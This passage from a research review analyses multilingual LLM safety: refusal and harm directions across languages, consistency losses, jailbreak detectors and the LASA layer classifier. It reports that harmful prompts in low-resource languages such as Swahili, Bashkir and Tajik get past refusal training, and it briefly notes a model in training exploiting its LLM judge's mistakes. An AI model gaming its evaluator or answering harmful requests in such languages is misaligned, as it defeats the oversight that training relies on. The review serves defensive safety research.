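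In Amharic, the probes did little better than chance. Bad translations explain some of this, but probably not all. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet the drop in AUC on Qwen was 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Drops also tended to be larger in languages that the model splits into more tokens per word, but Hindi had a small drop with about as many tokens per word as Amharic.

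Mean-centering could not repair these scores, since a constant offset doesn't affect AUC. But the experiment doesn't prove that information about harm is missing. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, so XSTest's harmful requests may be harder to recognise. The probes were also trained only on English, so a low score could mean that Amharic hidden states contain little information about harm, or that they contain it in a direction the English probe doesn't use. Balani and Panda chose the layer where each probe worked best in English, which on XSTest was layer 23 of Qwen's 28. If hidden states are grouped by language more strongly in the late layers than in the middle ones, as in the multilingual model described earlier, an English probe would transfer badly there even if the harm were represented.

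Probes trained separately in each language can help distinguish these explanations. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained such probes on three models in 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless version of similar length and structure. For the three better-resourced of their four language groups, which included Hindi and Swahili, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. In Yoruba and Zulu, they approached chance in the late layers.

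Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the main problem in languages like Hindi and Swahili is a harm signal that doesn't reach the refusal threshold, while in the lowest-resource languages the representation of harm breaks down. This explains more of the evidence than either diagnosis alone. However, their harmless prompts are easier to tell apart from harmful ones than XSTest's are, because they replace the dangerous words. For example, one pair changes a letter "inciting violence" into one "encouraging peace". A probe could therefore succeed by recognising a few alarming words.

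The probes' harm directions also differed between languages. They were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones even for well-resourced languages, and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource group. Some of this may be noise, because 770 prompts are too few to estimate a direction precisely in thousands of dimensions. But if the angles are roughly right, removing an offset would leave the harm directions in Yoruba nearly perpendicular to those in English.

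### How widely languages share a refusal direction

Other measurements make the languages look more alike. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who created PolyRefuse, compared refusal directions in 14 languages and found them approximately parallel. They computed these directions in much the same way as Aziz and colleagues computed harmfulness directions.

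Before computing a direction, they dropped the harmful prompts in each language that the model was not inclined to refuse. The parallel directions therefore describe cases where refusal works, and don't show that the same signal is present for harmful Yoruba prompts that a model answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each prompt lies closer to its own group than to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba scored between 0.22 and 0.32. Poor separation doesn't explain the failures well, because Yoruba scored higher than German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

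Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Answered after adding the English refusal direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
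| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, behaved much like English. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were almost at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova used for comparison, but the Bashkir direction matched the English one better at later layers, and the Tajik direction did so at earlier ones. A signal can therefore look absent because researchers measured it at the wrong layer, which is another reason for caution about Oppong and colleagues' figures from layer 16. The model also refused few Bashkir and Tajik prompts, so the directions computed from them may be noisy.

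In both studies, suppressing a direction from a language in which models reliably refuse weakened refusals in other languages, while suppressing directions from Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect.

Adding the English direction more than halved the number of harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik, so part of the refusal mechanism is available even in languages where the model almost never uses it. This supports the same conclusion as Aziz and colleagues' gate. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also reports stronger refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba using only English hidden states, though the transfer fails or reverses under some conditions. But adding a direction can make a model refuse more without making it better at recognising harm.

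The choice of judge also affects these comparisons. On 572 harmful Yoruba prompts from PolyRefuse, Wang and colleagues' figures imply that Gemma 2 9B refused 43%, while Aziz and colleagues report 67%. The two teams used different language models to label the replies. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 of their labels by hand and found 45 errors, including 32 answers that the judge had mislabelled as refusals.

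### Where language returns before the refusal

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan trace how Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that writes out its reasoning before answering, gets from recognising harm to refusing. They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and paired each harmful prompt with a matched harmless one.

At layer 11, in the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.90. The English difference was longer, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. On Oppong and colleagues' measure, the Indian languages would retain about 53% to 60% of the English signal. This pattern is much closer to the invented language with a weaker signal than to a language that represents harm in an unrelated way. The Indian languages have far more training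 data than Twi, and Sarvam's developers built the model for them.

The harm signal also affected refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 for every token the model wrote made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. The team had to keep adding the harmfulness direction throughout the reply because its effect on a single pass through the network faded within about two layers.

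The change that accompanied refusal happened mostly in the late layers and was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, with a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions. It also found that model families base refusals on different information, some on harm and at least one on broader moral content, so Sarvam's refusal mechanism may not be typical.

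Language seems to matter most along that late route. Each layer of Sarvam, a mixture-of-experts model, has many small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan found the ten experts per layer whose use best predicted harm in each language. At layer 11, the overlap between the English list and those of the Indian languages was 0.43, where 1 means identical lists. By the last layer it was 0.03, about what chance would give. A second model, Qwen3 30B, showed the same pattern. Kompella and Mahajan propose that this loss of overlap may cause the refusal gap, but they did not force the languages to share late experts and check whether refusals improved.

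If they are right, erasing language identity only in the middle layers, the so-called semantic bottleneck, would target the part of the network where representations are already most similar across languages. Erasing it in later layers might make the routes to refusal more similar, but would probably reduce language fidelity.

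## Pulling translations together during safety fine-tuning

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pulled translations together during safety fine-tuning. No one has yet run the same kind of experiment by erasing language identity, and this is one of the closest to it. Safety in low-resource languages improved greatly, but the models may simply have learned to refuse rather than to recognise harm in those languages.

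### The consistency loss

The team used GPT-4o to translate each English training prompt into nine other languages. The model reads every version, and the program takes the hidden state $h$ of the last prompt token, by default at the final layer. A linear map, which the model learns during the same training, turns $h$ into a shorter vector, and the program scales that vector to length 1:

$$r = Wh + b, \qquad z = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

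The vectors for the $m$ languages become the columns of a matrix $Z$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how far the columns extend along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the columns lie on one line, $\sigma_1$ equals $\sqrt{m}$ and the others are zero. The Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC) loss for one prompt is low when the first singular value is much larger than the rest:

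$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda L_{\text{cons}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss compares the singular values, and $L_{\text{align}}$ is an ordinary safety loss (DPO in the main experiments) on English prompts and answers. The other languages need translated prompts but no answers.

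With two languages, everything depends on the cosine $c$ of the angle between the two vectors. The singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$, which gives these losses at a temperature of 1:

| Cosine | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 1.265 | 0.632 | 0.426 |
| 0.9 | 1.378 | 0.316 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 0 | 0.218 |
| −0.9 | 1.378 | 0.316 | 0.297 |

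The last row shows a flaw in the loss. Vectors that point in nearly opposite directions lie close to one line, so they get the same loss as vectors that nearly coincide, and training would push them further apart. Bu and colleagues adapted the loss from *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which used it to match images, sound and text and assumed that matching items never have a negative cosine. Bu and colleagues don't state that assumption. The flaw probably did little harm, though. The bias $b$ is the same for every language, so it can tilt all the vectors to the same side, and on 20 test prompts the trained model's average similarity was high for every pair of languages.

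A second problem is that the loss compares each prompt only with its own translations, so giving every prompt, harmful or not, the same vector would minimize it. Liu and colleagues prevent this with an extra term that pushes different items apart, but the published MLC loss has no such term. DPO gives some protection, because the model still has to produce different answers to different English prompts. But the MLC team kept only training pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe, so little in the data discouraged refusing harmless prompts. Training against a language classifier can make harmful Swahili prompts resemble harmless English ones, and matching translations at least avoids that failure.

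The loss also acts on $z$, not on the hidden state $h$. The map $W$ could ignore the parts of $h$ that differ between languages, which would give a low loss and leave language identity in place. Training must have changed more than $W$, because the model doesn't use $W$ when it answers prompts, and its answers changed a great deal. But even without $W$, the loss could be low while the vectors for different languages remained far apart. At the temperature of about 0.2 that Bu and colleagues recommend, the loss would already be below 0.001 if every pair among ten languages had a cosine of 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. A probe might easily identify the language from vectors that far apart. Bu and colleagues report no such probe, so nobody knows how much language identity their method removes.

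### Safety in ten languages

The training set had 2,835 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. The test set had another 180 prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for safety, and replies scoring above 5 counted as safe. The table gives the share of safe replies. The last column is the standard deviation of that share across languages, calculated from the published variances.

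| Model and training | English | Worst language | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, unmodified | 93.3% | 6.1% (Swahili) | 59.6% | 36 points |
| SDRRL | 57.2% | 57.2% (English) | 70.3% | 7 |
| MPO | 81.1% | 4.4% (Swahili) | 65.5% | 24 |
| English DPO | 99.4% | 7.2% (Swahili) | 66.4% | 35 |
| English DPO with MLC | 99.4% | 91.1% (Pashto) | 95.9% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unmodified | 95.6% | 18.9% (Kurdish) | 81.8% | 26 |
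| SDRRL | 51.1% | 50.6% (Japanese) | 71.9% | 9 |
| MPO | 89.4% | 42.2% (Kurdish) | 79.0% | 13 |
| English DPO | 95.0% | 16.6% (Kurdish) | 81.5% | 26 |
| English DPO with MLC | 98.3% | 95.0% (Pashto, Kurdish) | 96.8% | 1 |

DPO in English barely improved the weakest languages, but adding the consistency loss brought them close to English. The loss also worked on smaller versions of Qwen, with averages of 94.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 92.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Combining the loss with supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO produced smaller gains.

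Bu and colleagues also measured pairwise agreement, the share of language pairs whose replies to the same prompt were both safe or both unsafe. For Qwen, it rose from 0.54 after English DPO to 0.97 with MLC. They report 0.999 for Gemma, which can't be right if it describes the same replies as Gemma's safety rates. Those rates differ by an average of 1.5 points between languages, so agreement can be at most about 0.985.

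The second test, MultiJail, has 315 harmful prompts that native speakers checked in every language. In the five languages it shares with the training data, Qwen's attack success rate was 17.3% before training, 10.5% after English DPO and 0.7% with MLC. In five languages outside the training data (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese), the rates were 8.1%, 3.6% and 0.5%. For Gemma, the rates in these unseen languages were 4.1%, 2.8% and 0.4%. The transfer to unseen languages is encouraging, but these were easy cases because English DPO alone reduced attack success to 5.7% or less in all five, and none was as vulnerable as Pashto or Kurdish.

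The two competing methods, SDRRL and MPO, need answers in every language. SDRRL trains on the model's own English answers and their translations. MPO trains the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones by as wide a margin in other languages as in English. MPO used about 15 million tokens of training data, compared with 1.8 million for MLC. Bu and colleagues ran both competing methods on their own dataset and acknowledge that this may have weakened the two methods. Something clearly went wrong when they trained Qwen with SDRRL, since the model's score on the English MMLU exam fell from 76.4% to 31.6%.

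MPO did better in a second study. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026, *Who Bridges Safety?*) also used it to train Gemma 2 9B and tested the model on MultiJail. Average attack success across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell by 40%, from 12.3% to 7.4%. In Bu and colleagues' results for the same five languages, it fell by only 20%, from 4.9% to 3.9%. The unmodified model's scores differ so much between the two papers that only the proportional changes are worth comparing. MLC's reduction, to 0.3%, is still far larger than either.

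### Refusals, or just fewer bad replies

Results for Swahili differ sharply between the two tests. Only 6.1% of the unmodified Qwen's replies were safe on the first test, but 30.8% of attacks succeeded on MultiJail. After MPO, 4.4% of replies were safe, but only 0.3% of attacks succeeded. This is probably because Qwen 7B writes poor Swahili. MultiJail's judge can label a reply invalid if it is irrelevant or isn't a natural sentence, while the first test's judge had to give every reply a safety score and may have given incoherent ones low scores. Some of MLC's improvement in Swahili, from 7.2% to 92.8%, may therefore come from replacing incoherent replies with clear refusals rather than from preventing harmful ones.

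Those refusals are often in English. Bu and colleagues mention that after MLC training, the models often answered low-resource prompts in English, which they attribute to having changed the final layer. The final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token determines the first token of the reply, so training that makes the Swahili state resemble the English one will tend to make the reply begin like an English refusal.

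Bu and colleagues also suggest that the models sometimes refuse harmful prompts because they can't reliably interpret the language. If so, the models might also refuse harmless prompts in that language. The paper's most serious omission is that it reports no false refusal rate. The models answered multiple-choice questions in many languages, so they don't refuse everything, but those questions don't test whether they refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

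### Stronger matching and noisier translations

The team tried several variants of the method on Qwen 7B and measured general knowledge with MMMLU-lite, a multiple-choice exam in 14 non-English languages.

| Version | Average safety | MMMLU-lite |
|---|---|---|
| English DPO only | 66.4% | 54.6% |
| Standard MLC | 95.9% | 52.7% |
| No linear map, loss applied directly to hidden states | 98.1% | 47.4% |
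| Small neural network (autoencoder) instead of the linear map | 83.2% | 47.4% |
| Average pairwise cosine instead of singular values | 98.1% | 45.9% |
| Translations from a weaker system (NLLB) | 96.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o translations, 30% of sentences damaged | 96.6% | 45.8% |

Applying the loss directly to the hidden states, or requiring every pair of vectors to point the same way, raised safety by about two points but lowered general knowledge scores by five to seven. The pairwise requirement also fixes the sign flaw, but the looser loss still seems preferable because it preserves more general knowledge. English MMLU scores stayed within half a point of each other in all these versions, so a developer who tested only in English would not have noticed the damage. With standard MLC, Gemma's MMMLU-lite score instead rose from 49.3% to 54.6%, which Bu and colleagues attribute to Gemma being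 a stronger multilingual model.

The choice of layer involved a similar trade-off. Matching at deeper layers made Qwen safer and its behaviour more consistent between languages, but multilingual knowledge improved with the loss at middle-to-late layers and dropped with it at the final one. *LASA* avoids the final layer by design. A large weight $\lambda$ had much the same effect as a deep layer. Safety was highest with $\lambda$ at about 0.8, but values from 0.2 to 0.4 were better for multilingual knowledge.

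The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the method teaches shared meaning. Bu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the translations by cutting sentences short, inserting random characters or adding unrelated text, and safety didn't fall at all. They conclude that safety is a high-level property that doesn't depend on precise translation. Another explanation is that precise meaning hardly mattered because the model could safely give the same generic refusal to almost any Swahili prompt in the training set. A simple control would be to pair each English prompt with the translation of a different prompt. If safety still rose to 95%, matched meaning would not be the cause. Testing harmless prompts in Swahili and Pashto would show whether the models had started refusing those too.

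Some evidence also goes against the premise that more similar representations produce more consistent behaviour. Ivanova found that the similarity of two languages' refusal directions didn't reliably predict whether a direction from one would change refusals in the other. The finding doesn't apply directly to MLC, because MLC matches whole prompts and trains the model's weights, but it does mean that high similarity between hidden states isn't evidence of safety by itself.

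### When one side of the match is less reliable

The MLC loss treats all languages alike, although English is the only language with safety answers. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026; not the PolyRefuse team) argues that related symmetric penalties can backfire. The paper is about different formats of the same request, such as a multiple-choice question and a role-play jailbreak. A program can check the multiple-choice answer exactly, but another language model has to judge the role-play, and the model in training can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

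The penalty they criticise, V-REx, adds the variance of the error rates to their average. Applied to English and Swahili, with error rates $R_{\text{En}}$ and $R_{\text{Sw}}$, the loss would be

$$L = \tfrac12\,(R_{\text{En}}+R_{\text{Sw}}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\,(R_{\text{En}}-R_{\text{Sw}})^2$$

Suppose the error rates are 10% in English and 50% in Swahili, and $\lambda$ is 5. The loss is then 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. If the English error rate rises to 30% and the Swahili rate stays the same, the loss falls to 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. Training can therefore reward the model for failing more often in English. Wang and colleagues prove that directions that lower the loss in this way generally exist once $\lambda$ exceeds 1 divided by the gap between the two error rates, or 2.5 in this example.

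Their remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), treats the reliable format's current error rate as a fixed target. The penalty changes only the unreliable format's error rate, so it doesn't reward the model for getting worse at the reliable format. They trained Qwen2.5 14B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. They counted a request as handled correctly only if the model got every version right.

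| Training | Safety | Safety, prompts built by a different procedure | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% | 13.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with the symmetric penalty | 35.4% | 8.8% | 60.7% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The symmetric penalty halved the safety score but did little harm in maths. Wang and colleagues explain that a program can check most maths answers in any format, so neither side of the match is much less reliable than the other.

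Low-resource prompts fit their description of an unreliable side, since the translation may be wrong and the model may barely understand it. But the MLC loss compares vectors, not error rates, so the proof doesn't cover it. In the main MLC results, the models mostly stayed as safe in English. Qwen 7B was equally safe with and without the loss, and Gemma became slightly safer. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen got worse, from 98.9% to 95.6%, a difference of six prompts. DPO probably protects English, because any change that makes the English answers worse raises the DPO loss. No such loss protects ordinary ability in the other languages, which was damaged when the team used noisy translations. The counterpart of AIR would hold the English vector fixed and move only the translations towards it. This would protect English further, but it wouldn't stop a bad translation from distorting the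 model's Swahili.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a one-way match of this kind to replies instead of hidden states. A frozen copy of the model is given a harmful prompt in both English and, for example, Bengali, with instructions to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The copy in training gets only the Bengali prompt and learns to predict the same tokens as the frozen one. This method needs no written answers, whereas MLC needs English ones. Because the model learns to imitate a Bengali reply, training shouldn't push it towards English refusals. Qin and colleagues report better safety than existing methods, including in languages outside the training data, with little loss of general ability.

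### A separate detector

A detector that only decides whether to block a prompt could discard all information about the prompt's language without harming the chat model's replies. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the detector MLJailDe on this principle. It runs before the chat model and uses DeBERTa, a small text encoder, to turn each prompt into a vector.

Their training loss pulls together all jailbreak prompts, whatever their language, and all benign ones, and pushes the two groups apart. For prompt $i$ with normalised vector $z_i$, it is

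$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other prompts in the batch with the same label. The sum in the denominator also includes prompts with the other label, so unlike MLC, this loss penalises giving every prompt the same vector. With a batch of 64 and the team's temperature of 0.1, it would be about 4.1 if all the vectors were identical and 3.4 if equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts sat at two opposite points. Training combines this clustering loss with an ordinary classification loss that gives extra weight to jailbreaks, which are the rarer class.

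Jiang and colleagues also tried pulling together only translations of the same prompt and pushing everything else apart, which is closer to what MLC does. The detector then caught every jailbreak but blocked many more benign prompts, so it worked less well than when they grouped prompts by harm.

The full system reached an F1 score of 98.5% across English and ten lower-resource languages. When the team left one language at a time out of training, F1 on the missing language averaged 97.1%. Burmese was the weakest at 87.7%, and the others were all above 96%. With six languages left out at once, F1 stayed above 95.8%.

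These scores rest on very little data. The team held out 60 of its 600 English prompts for testing, so each language's test set is a translation of the same 30 jailbreaks and 30 benign prompts. One more missed jailbreak lowers that language's detection rate by 3.3 points. The 98.5% was also the best of five runs, which averaged 97.3%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the translated training data rather than clustering. The detector caught only 10.6% of jailbreaks when trained on English alone. An ordinary DeBERTa classifier trained on the same translated data, without the clustering loss or the extra weighting, reached 96.8%, within the range of MLJailDe's five runs. In a separate comparison, removing just the clustering loss lowered F1 to 94.3%, below the score of the classifier that lacked both additions. With so few test prompts, differences of this size could easily be chance.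 GPT-5, with no special training and a one-line request to label each prompt safe or unsafe, scored 95.5%.

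## Reading harm from the layer least organised by language

MLJailDe runs separately from the chat model it protects. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached a harm detector to the chat model itself, at a middle layer where prompts group mainly by meaning, and trained the model to act on the detector's output. The safety training covered only English, Chinese and Korean, yet harmful answers became much rarer in Swahili too. The method looks for a layer where translations are already close, instead of pulling them together as the consistency loss does. It also doesn't erase language identity, despite its full name, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment.

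### The semantic bottleneck

To find that layer, Yang and colleagues recorded the hidden states of a set of prompts and their translations at every layer. They grouped the states once by language and once by meaning, so that a prompt and all its translations formed one group. They rated each grouping by its silhouette score. For a hidden state $x$, this is

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max\big(a(x),\,b(x)\big)}$$

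where $a(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to the other members of its own group, and $b(x)$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Averaging over all hidden states at layer $l$ gives one score for the grouping by meaning and one for the grouping by language. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where the first exceeds the second by the most:

$$L^{*} = \arg\max_{l}\;\big(S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}}\big)$$

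Suppose each hidden state in a layer has two entries. A question about bombs is at (3, 0) in English and (3, 1) in Swahili, and a question about bread is at (0, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Swahili. By symmetry, all four states have the same scores.

| Grouping | Distance within the group, $a$ | Distance to the other group, $b$ | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning | 1 | 3.08 | 0.68 |
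| By language | 3 | 2.08 | −0.31 |

The difference of 0.98 makes this a good candidate for the bottleneck. A harm classifier trained on the two English questions could put its cutoff at 1.5 on the first entry and would then classify the Swahili questions correctly. But the second entry still identifies the language every time. A layer can therefore have a very low silhouette score for language and still contain all the information needed to identify the language.

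The same is true of at least one real model, Qwen2.5 7B. Yang and colleagues place its bottleneck at layer 19 of 28, but linear probes trained by Punglia and colleagues identified the language almost perfectly at every layer. The classifier therefore gets a signal in which language matters less but is still present. Grouping by language also becomes strong again in the later layers, as the model prepares its output, and LASA does not prevent those layers from using it.

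Researchers could connect this work to the erasure proposal with a simple experiment. They could train the harm classifier at the bottleneck twice, once before and once after erasing language identity with LEACE, and compare its accuracy in Swahili. If erasure made no difference, as in the example above, the linear language information remaining at the bottleneck wasn't what limited transfer.

In all seven models for which the paper gives a position, the bottleneck was between 44% and 68% of the way through the layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 14 of 32. Translating the prompts with Google Translate or NLLB instead of GPT-4o made no meaningful difference. The exact layer depends on the selection criterion. Aziz and colleagues looked for the layer where removing the harmfulness direction most reduced refusals, and chose layer 15 for Qwen2.5 7B and layer 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, both four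 layers before the bottleneck.

### From a classifier to a refusal

Yang and colleagues froze the chat model's weights and trained a neural network with well under 1% as many parameters to label prompts as harmful or harmless from their hidden states at the bottleneck. They trained it on English, Chinese and Korean prompts.

They then fine-tuned the chat model with KTO, a form of preference training that needs each example answer to be marked only as desirable or undesirable, not paired with another answer. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer and $z$ the classifier's output, training raises the following quantity for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones:

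$$\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x,z)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a reference copy.

According to an appendix, when the classifier flags a prompt, the program inserts a short English warning before the reply, rather than giving the model a number as the equation suggests. The warning states that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse and reply safely in the user's language. If the classifier doesn't flag the prompt, the model answers as usual. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to follow a written warning, and the later layers no longer have to recognise harm in Swahili by themselves.

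This design avoids a problem with Aziz and colleagues' gate, which often flagged harmful prompts without getting the model to refuse them. The model can already follow a plain instruction to refuse, and training makes it do so more reliably.

Fine-tuning changes the hidden states after the classifier was trained on them, which may make the classifier less accurate. Yamamoto and colleagues had the same problem with their language eraser. Yang and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy after fine-tuning, but attack success was low, so the classifier probably still worked reasonably well.

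### Attack success in ten languages

The team took safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, with refusals written by GPT-4o, and added general conversation data from another collection. They compared LASA with six ordinary training methods that also used only English, Chinese and Korean. They tested on MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, in those three languages and seven others (Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

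The table gives attack success rates for the two most vulnerable languages and the average across both tests and all ten languages. ORPO, one of the ordinary methods, uses a single loss to train the model to imitate good answers and prefer them to bad ones.

| Model and training | Swahili, MultiJail | Swahili, HarmBench | Bengali, MultiJail | Bengali, HarmBench | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
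| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 46% | 58% | 39% | 65% | 24.7% |
| KTO | 19% | 25% | 9% | 15% | 4.4% |
| ORPO | 28% | 23% | 13% | 15% | 4.7% |
| LASA | 8% | 16% | 5% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unmodified | 56% | 86% | 27% | 52% | 18.8% |
| KTO | 57% | 73% | 11% | 28% | 10.7% |
| ORPO | 45% | 56% | 12% | 14% | 7.0% |
| LASA | 13% | 25% | 5% | 16% | 4.1% |

Qwen's results in Swahili are the most striking. The six ordinary methods left attack success on MultiJail between 44% and 57%, so some of them didn't reduce it at all, while LASA reduced it to 13%. On HarmBench, the six methods left it between 56% and 79%. LASA reduced it to 25%, but the model still gave harmful answers to a quarter of requests.

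Nearly all the scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test prompts per language. With that many prompts, a score of 13% could be off by six or seven points, but chance can't explain a difference of more than 30 points.

LASA's advantage was much smaller in languages other than Swahili. On HarmBench, ORPO was at least as safe as LASA in Bengali. Excluding Swahili, Qwen's average attack success across both tests was 2.4% with LASA and 2.1% with ORPO. Llama's was 1.8% with LASA and 2.4% with KTO. LASA therefore mainly fixed Swahili, the one language where ordinary training had failed badly. The method was designed for such languages, but one language is a narrow basis for a claim about low-resource languages in general.

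Swahili also has the least reliable scores. GPT-4o judged whether replies were safe, and the team checked 200 of its judgements on Llama's replies by hand, apparently 20 in each language. GPT-4o was right at least 95% of the time in every language except Swahili, where it was right 80% of the time. The paper doesn't report whether the mistakes made the model look safer or less safe.

The judge could choose only "safe" or "unsafe", so an incoherent reply could count as safe. Some of the published Swahili examples are close to incoherent. Asked where to find instructions for printing an unregulated gun, Qwen trained with LASA began its reply with a phrase that the paper translates as "Peacefully and without loss". In another example, Llama replied in Swahili to a request in Italian. Ordinary training also produced nonsense, including a Bengali answer that an orphanage is a natural substance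 that cannot be burned. These examples don't show how often this happened, but they make it risky to treat every "safe" reply as a competent refusal.

Larger models did about as well. Average attack success after LASA stayed near 4% for versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### The layer or the classifier

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the bottleneck. They tested this on Llama by training the classifier at four other layers, two near the input and two near the output. Attack success rose as the classifier moved away from the bottleneck in either direction. The rate was 8.0% with the classifier at the final layer, compared with 2.8% at the bottleneck and 4.4% for ordinary KTO.

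Adding a harm classifier isn't enough by itself, and a bad one can make the model less safe than having none. This is probably because the model learns to answer when the classifier gives no warning. If the classifier misses a harmful Swahili prompt, the model is less likely to refuse it.

*OMNIGUARD* provides independent support for choosing the layer carefully. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a small harm classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B and never changed the chat model. They chose the layer with a different measure, the average similarity between English sentences $e_i$ and their translations $t_i$, minus the average similarity between sentences that aren't translations of each other:

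$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i,t_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,t_j)$$

This was highest at layer 57 of 81. Averaged over four toxicity tests, the classifier was right 73% of the time at that layer, compared with 64% at layer 10, 67% at layer 75 and 58% at the last layer.

Both studies show that the final layer is a poor place to detect harm across languages, but neither shows that this is because language dominates there. The final layer mostly carries what the model needs to choose its next token, so harm might be hard to detect there in English too. A more direct test would measure the classifier's accuracy in English and Swahili at every layer. If only the Swahili accuracy fell in the last layers, language would be the likely cause.

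It is also unclear how much of the improvement requires a classifier inside the model. Yang and colleagues combined their classifier with three kinds of fine-tuning. The table compares attack success for each kind with and without the classifier, averaged over both tests and all ten languages.

| Fine-tuning method | Llama, no classifier | Llama, with classifier | Qwen, no classifier | Qwen, with classifier |
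|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| KTO | 4.4% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 4.1% |
| ORPO | 4.7% | 2.9% | 7.0% | 3.7% |

Adding the classifier and its warning helped in all six cases and made the choice of fine-tuning method matter less. But any accurate detector might have the same effect. The experiments lack a control with the same fine-tuning and written warning, but with the warning triggered by a separate multilingual detector such as MLJailDe. If that worked as well, the bottleneck would still be a convenient place to detect harm with little extra compute, since the chat model computes those hidden states anyway, but it wouldn't be essential to the result.

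A second useful control would be to insert the warning without fine-tuning. Aziz and colleagues' gate improved refusals without changing any weights. However, it worked best with example prompts in each target language, while LASA needed no Swahili examples.

### Competence and recognising harm

A classifier can use only what the model has understood. To measure this dependence, Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. For each, they took its accuracy in Swahili on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and the harm classifier's accuracy on Swahili prompts. The points lay close to the curve

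$$A_{\text{harm}} = c\,\big(1 - a\,e^{-b\,A_{\text{MMLU}}}\big)$$

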